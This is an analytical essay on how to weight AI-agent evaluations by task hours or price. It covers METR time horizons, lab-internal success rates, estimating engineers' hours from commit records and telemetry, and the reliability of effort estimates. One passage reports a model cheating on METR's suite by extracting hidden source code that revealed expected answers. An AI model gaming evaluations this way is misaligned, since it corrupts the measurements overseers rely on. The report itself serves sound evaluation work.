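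Work inside an AI lab often has these features. An engineer who fixes a stalled training run may need access to a private codebase and a running cluster, and may have to ask a colleague why someone changed a setting last month. It may take days to learn whether the fix worked. A lab would be reluctant to give an outsider that access, and explaining the problem could take longer than solving it.

Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work come closer to this, although Epoch does not build frontier models. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the tasks require models to gather context, use tools and handle the complexity that employees face. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. They scored 17.9% and 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index, but the difference doesn't show that Epoch's work is easier, because Epoch gives partial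 credit for meeting parts of its marking scheme, while a freelance project passes or fails as a whole.

The selection of freelance jobs can also make agents look worse. *Remote Labor Index* excludes content writing because AI could already do many of those projects and including them would have added little information. That is sensible for a test meant to track progress, but it makes the score an underestimate of how much freelance work agents can do. Weighting by price cannot make up for these missing jobs or for the occupations that GDPval leaves out.

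### The case for payouts

The best argument for payouts is that a real buyer accepted the price. A client who overpays loses money and a freelancer who undercharges loses time, so both have a reason to get the price right. An expert who values a task at $500 loses nothing if no client would pay more than $50, and most of OfficeVal's prices are estimates like this. A payout also shows that somebody wanted the work done, which may not be true of a task an expert wrote for a benchmark.

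The errors may matter less than their number suggests, because they bias an agent's score only if they correlate with its results. If some projects are expensive because the freelancer lived in Zurich, and agents are no better or worse at those projects, the extra weight only makes the score noisier. Weighting by pay can bias the score when pay and AI ability both depend on the type of work, as they seem to in $OneMillion-Bench.

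A lab's internal AI development tickets have no payouts because nobody buys them one at a time. The lab could hire outside contractors for a sample of its more self-contained tickets and compare what they charge with its own estimates. This would be a useful check on the estimates for small, separable work, but it would not put a price on fixing a stalled training run.

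## Is task length better used as a weight or as a scale?

A lab whose tickets have no price can still estimate how many hours a person would need for each one. It can use those hours as a scale rather than as weights, and report how often the agent succeeds at each task length, either as a curve or as success rates for bands such as two to four hours.

The curve contains more information than the weighted score. A team that knows how its hours divide among task lengths can calculate the score from the curve, but it can't work out the curve from the score. In the earlier example, the team has eight one-hour items, one 12-hour item and one 40-hour item. Weighted by hours, an agent that solves only the 12-hour item scores 20%, while an agent that solves all eight short ones scores 13%. A manager deciding what to delegate would want to know that the higher-scoring agent fails every short job,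 which the score doesn't show.

### How METR builds its scale

The best-known use of length as a scale is METR's time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions that take seconds to software jobs of up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no human times.

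METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. The geometric mean suits a scale on which each step is a doubling, but it makes a poor weight because it undercounts labour, especially on tasks where people's times vary widely. An employer who has both people do the job pays for ten hours, but counting each attempt as four hours gives only eight. The employer also pays for any failed attempts, which METR's lengths leave out.

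Agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human length of the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fit finds two numbers for each agent, the horizon h and the steepness β. The formula is easier to read as odds:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

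An agent has a 50% chance of completing a task exactly as long as its horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the horizon. A factor of five means the steepness β is about 0.86. An agent with that β and a 10-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks and 23% of 40-hour tasks.

METR's fit does weight tasks, but to account for similarity among them rather than for their length or value. Many of the tasks are variations on one another, so each gets a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore has a total weight of 4, whereas 16 unrelated tasks would have a total weight of 16. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain this choice in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's newer suite of 228 tasks in 79 families. Equal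 task weights describe a task drawn at random, equal family weights describe a family drawn at random, and METR's rule is a compromise between the two.

### The latest horizons and their limits

METR's time horizon estimates range from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are not strictly comparable, because METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026 and corrected a calculation error in March. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Newsroom America puts the doubling time at four months.

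Task length is a reliable scale only over the range of lengths that the test tasks cover. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. An agent that solves nearly every task leaves few failures for estimating the 50% point. METR has since added longer tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising with length in the same way.

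Cheating can also change the result. When METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the suite, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. A weighted score would have the same problem, since someone still has to decide whether s is 1 or 0 for each of them.

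A more important limit for an AI lab is that METR's scale uses the time a new hire or freelancer with little context would need. On a few of METR's own code changes, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. The agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict and were worse than the maintainers' times would suggest. So a fix that takes a lab's engineer one hour may be a task of 5 to 18 hours on METR's scale, and looking up one hour on METR's curve would give far too high a success rate.

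Task length is also only a partial guide to difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rises with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement.

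### OpenAI's success rates on its own research

OpenAI has published success rates by length for real work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports how often agents completed research tasks without human intervention:

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

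Both the lengths and the success rates are estimates. The length bands reflect the effort a person would have needed, whereas METR uses timed attempts for most of its tasks. A task counts as a success only if the agent finished it without a researcher stepping in. OpenAI used an updated method for the comparison and cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise can't be read purely as a gain in capability.

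A very rough fit of METR's curve to these figures, treating the bands as tasks of three and six hours, puts the 50% horizon at about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October, 2.6 times as long. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. The 80% figures are weak evidence because they come from extending the curve far below the shortest band. Still, the same four success rates can suggest rapid progress at one level of reliability and very little at another.

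In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the 80% level to argue that charts like METR's badly mislead readers about real work. Naam estimates METR-style horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and compares them with the labs' internal data. For the same models, the estimated benchmark horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon is about 12 minutes.

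A large gap between benchmark tasks and real work is believable. Newsroom America also notes that OpenAI's models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. But the 80% level probably exaggerates the gap. Suppose 15% of real tasks fail whatever their length, because the agent lacks a permission or the request was badly worded. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent must then solve 94% of the others. With a β of 0.86, that makes its 80% horizon five times shorter, while its 50% horizon shrinks by only about a third. (Naam responds to a version of this objection, under the heading "Impossible Tasks".)

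These failures should still count in an estimate of how much work an agent could take over, because a researcher has to spend time finding the missing permission or rewriting the request. The low internal figures may understate what the models can do on tasks without these problems, but they may still be the better guide to how much of OpenAI's work the models can finish.

### From duration bands to a score by hours

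Grouping the items in the weighted-score formula by length gives

score by hours = sum over bands of (share of hours in the band × success rate in the band)

This is exact if each band's success rate is weighted by hours. A plain success rate is a good approximation in a narrow band but can be inaccurate in an open-ended one, because it counts a 10-hour item and a 100-hour item the same.

The table applies the formula to 100 hours of work by an imaginary team. The success rates for the two middle bands are OpenAI's October figures, and everything else is assumed:

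| Band | Share of hours | Mean length | Items | Success rate | Hours covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 2 hours | 20% | 1 hour | 20.0 | 60% (assumed) | 12.0 |
| 2 to 4 hours | 25% | 3 hours | 8.3 | 46% | 11.5 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 25% | 6 hours | 4.2 | 35% | 8.8 |
| Over 8 hours | 30% | 20 hours | 1.5 | 15% (assumed) | 4.5 |
| Total | 100% | | 34.0 | | 36.8 |

The agent solves 17.5 of the 34 items, or about 52%, but covers about 37% of the work when items are weighted by hours. Most of the difference comes from the longest band, which has 30% of the hours but only 4% of the items. If the two middle bands had March's success rates and nothing else changed, the agent would cover 26% by hours and 43% by count.

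The same agent would do much worse for a team with longer jobs. If the four bands made up 5%, 10%, 15% and 70% of the team's hours, the agent's score weighted by hours would be 23%. This is a good reason to publish the success rate for each band, so that each lab can apply its own hours.

A single horizon is not enough for this calculation. Suppose two agents both have a horizon of four hours, but one reaches 80% success at two hours and the other only at 48 minutes. If every item on the imaginary team's list has the mean length for its band, the first agent solves 75% of the items and the second 65%. When items are weighted by hours, the second agent scores higher, 46% to 44%, because its success rate falls more slowly on long items.

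The 37% is not an estimate for OpenAI, because the success rates behind it cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and the imaginary team's hour shares could be far from OpenAI's. If researchers keep for themselves the jobs they expect agents to fail, the success rate across all the work in a band would be lower than the measured rate.

### Which questions need which view

The success rate at a given task length is more useful for deciding whether to delegate a particular ticket. A curve of success rate against task length also suits comparisons between models or over time, because changes in one team's workload don't affect it as long as the test tasks stay the same. Estimating the share of a team's labour that an agent could take over requires weighting tasks by hours, and the horizon alone is not enough.

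METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel. That is sensible for measuring difficulty, but an agent that solved them all would still replace 1,000 hours of labour for the employer.

If every task length is twice what it should be, the horizon, which uses length as a scale, doubles, but the score weighted by hours stays the same because the error cancels. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a plausible systematic error in human times could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

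Task length also has to predict success to be useful as a scale, but not as a weight. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR experiment that found a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and another study that found the same across a wide range of economically relevant tasks. If success is unrelated to length, the curve of success against length is flat and the time horizon is meaningless, but the score weighted by hours is still valid.

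### Kinds of work that one horizon hides

From 1 August to 18 October, OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a trained model for its users. This 54-percentage-point gap is about five times the gap between the two duration bands in October. If the monitoring tasks were shorter, that could explain some of the gap, but EconoTimes doesn't give their lengths.

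An agent's score can therefore depend heavily on the work mix, meaning how an organisation divides its hours among kinds of work. If a team split its hours equally between monitoring and serving code, the agent would cover 52% of the work, assuming its success rates also hold when work is measured in hours. If the team spent only a fifth of its hours on monitoring and the rest on serving code, the agent would cover 36%. A single horizon for "AI research" would not reflect this difference.

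METR likewise expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Newsroom America reports that METR now rates models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. There is no obvious way to convert these ratings into hours.

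A lab could avoid much of this problem by measuring the success rate for each kind of work within each duration band, then weighting each rate by that combination's share of the lab's hours. Eight kinds of work and four bands would make 32 cells, one for each combination. With 20 items per cell, the lab would need 640 items, and the success rate in a typical cell would still be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. A more practical design would use all four bands only for the kinds of work that take up most of the hours, and report one success rate for each of the others.

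## Can the hours an engineer spent be recovered from project records?

OfficeVal and METR's task suite timed people as they worked. A lab that wants to weight tickets its engineers have already finished usually has no such timings, so it has to estimate the hours from what its software tools recorded. These records give a fair idea of how long someone spent writing code but miss much of the other work on a ticket.

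### What the records contain

An issue tracker records when someone opened a ticket, who took it on and when it closed. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, stores each saved set of changes as a commit with an author and a timestamp. On sites such as GitHub, engineers bundle their commits into a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the main code, and the site logs each comment, approval and merge.

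Nearly all the times in project records are points in time. A commit at 15:30 shows that the engineer saved some work then, but not whether the work took ten minutes or two days. The timestamps can also be wrong. *Estimating Software Contribution Time from Git and GitHub Metadata* (Stenzel, 2026) describes earlier research in which moving a project between systems left implausibly old dates and rewriting its history put commits out of order.

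The time from opening to closing a ticket is easy to calculate, but it isn't the time an engineer spent working on it. A ticket can wait days for someone to start it and days more for a reviewer, while the engineer works on other things. If an engineer has four tickets open all week, the elapsed times add up to four weeks for one week of work.

Elapsed time is useful for measuring how quickly a team delivers. *EngThrive* (2026), a framework for measuring developers' work, uses it to track how long an idea takes to reach customers, and warns that pull request speed leaves out everything before the first commit and after the last merge. Review time can also include waiting. According to *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023), Meta measures how long a change is under review or waiting for one, and separately tracks the labour, which is the time people spend on reviews.

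### Grouping commits into sessions

A common way to turn commits into hours is to assume that commits close together belong to one stretch of work. *Git hours*, a free tool, goes through the commits in order and compares their times. If the gap between two commits is no longer than a set maximum, it counts as work. A longer gap ends the session. Since nobody knows how long the engineer worked before the first commit of a session, the tool adds a fixed allowance:

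hours = sum of gaps within sessions + number of sessions × allowance

For Bootstrap, a widely used web-design toolkit, this gives 6,345 hours for 9,705 commits, or about 39 minutes per commit.

The result depends heavily on the maximum gap and the allowance. Ecosyste.ms' *git-hours* describes a version that sets both to 120 minutes by default, while *git-time*, a similar tool, uses 90 and 25 minutes. DX's *GitHub Pull Request Time Estimation Algorithm* applies the same method to individual pull requests, which is closer to what a lab would need to weight its tickets.

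There is little evidence that such methods recover the right hours. *Calculating the Costs of Inner Source Collaboration by Computing the Time Worked* (Buchner and Riehle, 2022) estimates the time behind each commit so that companies can divide costs between their units for tax purposes. Buchner and Riehle evaluated the method through feedback from a large corporation and the German finance ministry, which is good evidence that accountants can use it, but not that the hours are right. Stenzel improved a method for estimating time per commit, partly by separating combined commits and removing ones that took no effort. This cut the number of implausibly long estimates by more than 24%, but Stenzel also had no timed hours to compare the estimates with.

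### Calibrating on what developers report

Robles, Capiluppi and colleagues (2022), in *Development Effort Estimation in Free/Open Source Software*, asked developers how much they worked. They emailed 6,699 contributors to six open-source projects, received 1,028 replies, and looked for the number of commits that best separated full-time developers from everyone else. With θ for that threshold and a for a developer's commits over six months, the model is

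effort = 6 person-months × min(a/θ, 1)

For OpenStack, a cloud-computing platform, θ is 12. A developer with two commits gets one person-month, and anyone with 12 or more gets the full six. The project's total comes to 8,655 person-months, about half the 17,400 it would be if every contributor worked full time. (Robles and colleagues first removed commits by automated accounts, which made up almost a quarter of the total.)

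The threshold was chosen so that the two kinds of mistake, missing full-time developers and wrongly counting others as full-time, cancel out. The published figures imply that at 12 commits, the model misclassifies about a quarter of the 91 OpenStack developers who gave their status, but misses only one more full-timer than it wrongly adds. The estimate can therefore work well for a project's total but be badly wrong for individuals. For example, a full-time developer with six commits would be credited with three person-months instead of six.

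The total is hard to check too, since open-source projects rarely keep timesheets. OpenStack members told Robles and colleagues that the estimates sounded reasonable. But the estimate for late 2013 equals about 440 people working full time, while the OpenStack Foundation put the number of professional developers at just over 250. Volunteers and occasional contributors would have to make up the difference, which seems like a lot.

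The threshold also varies by project, from 12 in OpenStack to 36 or 37 in MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. By this measure, an OpenStack commit represents about three times as much work as a MediaWiki commit, so a lab could not use another team's threshold.

### Recording activity in the tools

Large companies can log what engineers do on their computers. *What's DAT?* (Beller, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's diff authoring time, the active time spent on a "diff", Meta's name for something like a pull request. Software on the engineer's computer records which application is in front and whether anyone is using the mouse or keyboard. An algorithm assigns each stretch of activity in the code editor to the next commit, then adds up the stretches for all the commits in a diff. It also adds a few minutes of activity in other coding tools just before those stretches.

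Meta validated its algorithm better than the builders of the commit-based methods validated theirs. Researchers recorded the screens of developers working on about 20 diffs and timed every action. The algorithm's times were within 5% of the researchers' on average, and where the two disagreed, the recording often showed that the algorithm was right. In a survey covering 968 diffs, developers reported slightly longer times than the algorithm calculated.

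The 5% covers only on-screen work. The method misses meetings, sketching on paper and any coding that never becomes a diff, so Beller and colleagues treat the 5% as a minimum.

Google's system covers more kinds of work. *Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs*, by Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues, describes how it combines logs from dozens of tools, including email, calendars, code search and code review. The system groups events into one session if they happen on the same day, are within 10 minutes of each other, and don't belong to different tasks. A session runs from its first event to its last.

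Jaspan and colleagues compared the logs with diaries that 25 engineers kept for a day, using a score that runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Email scored 0.84, reviewing 0.81, meetings 0.74, reading documentation 0.70 and coding 0.69. Development time, which covers development activities of any type, scored only 0.45, though it is the closest of these measures to the human labour time needed for weighting. The worst mismatches came from tools without logs, missing meetings, multitasking and engineers who forgot to write things down, so errors in the diaries explain some of the disagreement.

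### One ticket, several answers

Suppose an engineer fixes a bug that stops training runs from resuming after a crash. The ticket opens at 10:00 on a Monday and closes at 10:00 on the Wednesday of the following week, nine days later. All the times here are invented:

| Day | Work | Active time | Commits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday | Reads crash logs, sketches possible causes on a whiteboard | 3 h | None |
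| Wednesday | Writes the fix | 2 h 40 min | 14:00, 14:50, 15:30 |
| Thursday | Writes tests, asks for a review | 2 h | 10:20, 11:40 |
| Thursday night and Friday | Starts an overnight test run, checks the results | 40 min | None |
| Second Tuesday | Makes the changes the reviewer asked for | 50 min | 16:00, 16:30 |

The engineer worked for 9 hours 10 minutes. (The reviewer's time is left out, because a fix written by an agent would need a review too.) The records give very different answers:

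| Method | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening to closing | 9 days | 216 h |
| Sessions, 120-minute allowance | 200 min of gaps + 3 × 120 min | 9 h 20 min |
| Sessions, 25-minute allowance | 200 min of gaps + 3 × 25 min | 4 h 35 min |
| OpenStack's commit threshold | 1 merged commit = 1/12 of six months | about 87 h |
| Editor telemetry | 2 h 40 min + 2 h + 50 min | 5 h 30 min |

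The 120-minute allowance comes closest, but only because the six hours it adds for work before the first commits happen to roughly match the time the method misses elsewhere. The 87-hour estimate is far too high, though Robles and colleagues did not intend their model for single tickets. The estimate treats the ticket as one commit because OpenStack, like many projects, usually combines a change's commits into one before merging. If this team did the same and kept no other record, the 120-minute allowance would give 2 hours and the other session method would give 25 minutes.

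*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, finds that studies measure task completion time so differently that readers can usually compare only whether it rose or fell. A lab should therefore measure time the same way for every ticket.

Even then, the weights can be wrong. Telemetry captures 60% of the work on this bug, but might capture nearly all of a nine-hour job spent rewriting old code. If an agent can do the rewrite but not the bug fix, it scores 50% when weighted by true hours and 62% when weighted by telemetry. The telemetry score is higher because it undercounts the hours on the ticket the agent fails. A lab could correct for this by asking engineers to keep diaries for a sample of tickets of each kind. If telemetry typically captures 60% of debugging time, dividing the logged debugging hours by 0.6 gives a better weight.

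### The familiar engineer or the newcomer?

Accurate records would still leave the question of whose hours to use. For four of the issues on which METR compared outside contractors with the maintainers of its code, Kwa and colleagues give both times:

| Work | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix an error in a plotting step | 5 min | 81 min | 16 |
| Change the weights in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 6 |
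| One half of an issue that contained two jobs | 5 min | 69 min | 14 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 |
| Total | 35 min | 356 min | 10 |

(The contractor did a slightly different version of the third. The contractor's answer to the second needed changes before anyone could merge it, so the true ratio there is probably higher.)

The ratio varies from 6 to 19, so the difference doesn't cancel out of a weighted score. The statistical change accounts for 57% of the maintainers' time and 32% of the contractors'. METR also tried several models on these issues, including OpenAI's o1, which is now very old. Its average score on the four issues is 43% with equal weights, 36% weighted by contractor time and 25% weighted by maintainer time. These scores show that the choice of whose time to use can matter almost as much as the decision to weight at all, though four issues are too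 few to judge o1 by.

The contractors' times are closer together because newcomers spend much of their time learning what a maintainer already knows, even when the fix is small. One contractor had to learn what DVC was because the code relied on it. Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Annotators had estimated that four of the tasks would each take under 15 minutes for an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks estimated at one to four hours took them between two and three hours. Weighting items by a newcomer's hours therefore probably gives small items too much weight.

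The hours of engineers who already know the code are better than contractors' times for estimating how much of a lab's labour an agent could take over, because they are the hours the lab would get back. A maintainer's five minutes on a ticket depend on months of learning the code, which the lab also paid for. Those months support everything the maintainer does, so adding all of them to each small ticket would count them many times. Contractors' times are still the better guide to whether an agent will succeed.

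### Experiments, queues and dead ends

Machine-learning work makes the hours harder to recover. A researcher might wait two days for computing power, start a 14-hour training run and check its progress a few times during the evening. The ticket is open for nearly three days, but the researcher might have worked for only an hour. Google's method correctly leaves out the run because it builds sessions only from what the person actively does. But it could also miss most of the checking, because a session with a single click has no length.

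Failed runs can leave even less of a record. After a week of trying different settings, a researcher might commit one changed number. One of Stenzel's additions estimates time from the number of changed lines, and a method like that would give the week's work very little weight.

How to count time spent on abandoned branches, the separate copies of the code in which people try out ideas, depends on the agent's task. Suppose a researcher spends ten hours on each of four ideas and only the last one works. Meta's measure would count ten hours, because the other three ideas never became a diff. Beller and colleagues say that coding time without a resulting diff may represent "wasteful" effort, but in research some dead ends are unavoidable. The item should count for 40 hours if the agent has to find a change that works, but only ten if the task description already gives the winning idea. In the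 second case, the 30 hours of searching belong to a separate item that the benchmark doesn't include.

### When agents write the commits

All of these methods assume a person did the work behind each record. An agent that commits every ten minutes from 20:00 to 06:00 under an engineer's name would add a 12-hour session to the engineer's total, including the 120-minute allowance. Robles and colleagues could remove bots because the bots had their own accounts, but this doesn't work when a person and an agent share one.

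Telemetry can assign time to the wrong work item when an engineer runs several agents at once. Meta's method assumes that an engineer's activity at any moment belongs to one diff, but someone supervising three agents may be thinking about one while reading the output of another. *The Substrate Collapse* (2026), which argues that AI-written code undermines measures based on authorship, describes a METR study in which measurements of working time were unreliable for developers running several agents at once. METR also could not get a reliable estimate of how much AI sped developers up, mainly because they increasingly refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Reviews may leave fewer traces as well. The same paper cites industry data showing a sharp rise in the share of pull requests merged without review.

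Even a perfect time log would give the wrong weight to a ticket that an agent helped with. If an engineer spends 30 minutes supervising an agent on a job that would have taken six hours by hand, the log shows 30 minutes. Using that figure would underweight the items that agents are good at and make the agent's score too low. Tickets from before the team used agents avoid this problem, but they may not resemble the team's current work. For newer tickets, the lab can pay someone to do a sample without AI, or ask engineers how long the work would have taken by hand.

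## How far can estimates of effort be trusted?

Asking engineers how long tickets take is far less work than timing them, and many tickets already have an estimate from when the team planned them. A language model can add estimates for thousands more. These estimates are often good enough to tell a large ticket from a small one, but a weighted score also depends on how much larger it is, because a ticket estimated at 40 hours counts 40 times as much as one estimated at one hour.

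### Story points

Many software teams estimate in story points, which Pasuksmit, Thongtanunam and Karunasekera (2022) describe as a unit for the relative effort of a work item. A team that gives a login bug 2 points and a database migration 8 expects the migration to take about four times the effort. A point does not stand for a fixed number of hours.

Within one team this does no harm, because the unit cancels out of the weighted score. Between teams it can do a lot. Suppose two teams each have 100 hours of tickets, and one team counts an hour as a point while the other counts four hours as a point. Their lists add up to 100 points and 25 points. An agent that can do all of the first team's work and none of the second's scores 50% by hours but 80% by points. Commeyne, Abran and Djouab, in *Effort Estimation with Story Points and COSMIC Function Points*, also object that story points do not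 allow comparisons across projects or organisations. (The site that hosts their study promotes a rival measure of software size, but the objection is sound.)

Points are also a rough guide to time within a single project. *On the Relationship Between Story Points and Development Effort* (Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro, 2022) compared points with development time for 37,440 tickets in 37 open-source projects. The correlation was strong in 7% of the projects, medium in 58% and low in 35%. The paper also checked whether time rose in proportion to points, as it should if points are to serve as weights, and found misestimates in 78% of cases. Many tickets had only an approximate time, which would weaken the correlation even if the points were perfect. But results were similar where the actual time was available, so bad time data can't be the whole explanation.

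Estimates in hours may be no better. According to *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research* (2026), a post on Shape of Code, a blog about software data, about 33% of people's estimates for tasks of a few hours are right, 66% are within a factor of two and 95% are within a factor of four. Shape of Code also found about the same spread for a three-person team that estimated in story points and recorded its hours. That is only one small team, but the result suggests that the errors come more from estimating than from the choice of unit.

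A lab using points as weights also has to choose between the original and revised points. Pasuksmit and colleagues found that in seven open-source projects, an average of 10% of work items had their points changed. The revised points probably reflect a better understanding of the work. Using original points for some items and revised points for others would give more weight to the items that someone had revised upwards.

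### What experts get wrong

GDPval and $OneMillion-Bench get their hours from experts, so research on expert estimates applies to them as well as to tickets. Most of that research is about forecasts. Someone who estimates a ticket after it is finished knows about any unexpected problems and should be more accurate than someone who estimated it beforehand. However, the estimates stored in issue trackers are usually forecasts.

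Expert forecasts of effort are less optimistic than is often assumed. In *Time Predictions*, a book based on a systematic review, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) report that studies typically find an average error of 20–30%, with no general tendency to underestimate. Estimates for small software tasks were unbiased or too high, while projects of at least 100 hours had a median overrun of about 20%. Older surveys of whole projects look worse. *Efficient Indicators to Evaluate the Status of Software Development Effort Estimation* (2012) summarises several in which 59–76% of projects exceeded their estimated effort, with overruns of 18–41%.

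Estimates are hard to trust partly because people mean different things by them. In one study that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, software developers estimated a programming task and then explained what their number meant. For 37% it was the time needed if nothing went wrong, and for 27% it was the most likely time. Another 9% had given a figure they were very unlikely to exceed, and 22% did not know what they had meant. Two engineers who agree completely about a ticket could therefore estimate very different hours for it.

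The difference between the most likely time and the mean is large because actual times are right-skewed. A task can take far longer than usual but can't take less than zero time, and delays leave more time for further delays. In Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's example of a drive to work, the most likely time is 30 minutes but the mean is 40. Adding up the most likely times for ten trips gives 300 minutes, but the trips will probably take about 400. The mean is the useful figure for weighting because the weights are supposed to add up to the total labour. Using the most likely time would give too little weight to research tickets with many possible dead ends if, as is probable, their times are more skewed than those of routine fixes. If every ticket had the same skew, it would shrink all the weights by the same proportion and not change the score.

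Irrelevant numbers can move an estimate much further than any of this. In an experiment by Jørgensen's group, software professionals estimated a task after hearing how long the customer expected it to take. They had instructions to ignore the expectation:

| Customer's expectation | Median estimate |
| --- | --- |
| None given | 160 hours |
| 800 hours | 300 hours |
| 40 hours | 100 hours |
| 4 hours | 60 hours |

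This is anchoring, in which an estimate shifts toward a number the estimator has just seen. Even the absurd four-hour figure cut the estimate by more than half. A field experiment with software companies also found anchoring, though the effect was somewhat weaker. An engineer who knows that an agent finished a ticket in six minutes could easily assign the ticket too few hours.

An estimate can also shift toward the size of the previous ticket on the list. Professionals who had just estimated a large task gave a median estimate of 195 hours for a medium-sized one, compared with 95 hours among those who had just estimated a small task.

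Obsolete text in a ticket can also inflate estimates. In *Is it Possible to Disregard Obsolete Requirements?*, Gren and Berntsson Svensson (2021) ran six experiments in which students and practitioners saw obsolete requirements alongside the current ones. The estimates were too high in all six. If a ticket's scope shrank partway through, an estimator would do better with a description that leaves out the dropped requirements.

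Training seems to improve estimates less than one would hope. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe programmes in which people compared their estimates with the actual times and analysed what had gone wrong, without becoming more accurate. The best signs of a good estimator are experience with very similar work and a record of accurate estimates, but neither is very reliable.

### Can a language model do the estimating?

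Attempts to automate estimation predate today's models and have had modest results. *Agile Effort Estimation* (2022), a replication study, found that a deep-learning system for predicting story points rarely beat a baseline that guesses the median. A post on Shape of Code gives reasons to doubt that newer models can do much better. Good training data would need the task description, the code before the change, the actual time and the developer's skills, but the public datasets are small and incomplete. The post also criticizes researchers for training models on human estimates and then scoring them against human estimates, which shows little about how well the models predict real hours.

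Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) avoids that last problem. Its main analysis used Claude to estimate how long the work in 100,000 conversations would take a professional without AI. To check the method, Anthropic used 1,000 software tickets from open-source projects, each with a developer's estimate and a tracked time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only each ticket's title and description, while the developers knew the code and how long similar jobs had taken.

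| Estimator | Correlation of rankings | Correlation of log hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten solved examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic concludes that Claude's estimates are only slightly worse than the developers'. That is fair for rankings. Weights depend on how much longer one ticket is than another, which the second column measures better, and there the gap is wide. Squaring the correlations, the developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variation in log hours and Claude's for about 21%. (The developers may have had some unearned help, since a person who knows the estimate might log a time close to it.)

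Claude also overestimated the time short tickets would take and underestimated the time for long ones. This matters more for weighting than the low correlation does, because it makes the weights more equal. The ten examples barely helped. Rewording the prompt also made little difference, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions, though this consistency doesn't mean the estimates were accurate.

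Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old and did better than Sonnet 4, so current models may be more accurate. Three studies from 2026 used other models, but none compared the models' estimates with recorded times for the kind of work a lab would want to weight.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. GPT-5 read a compressed version of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed. METR compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 human estimates, most of them by the people who had run the sessions. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and usually higher. The correlation between the two, measured in log hours, was 0.83.

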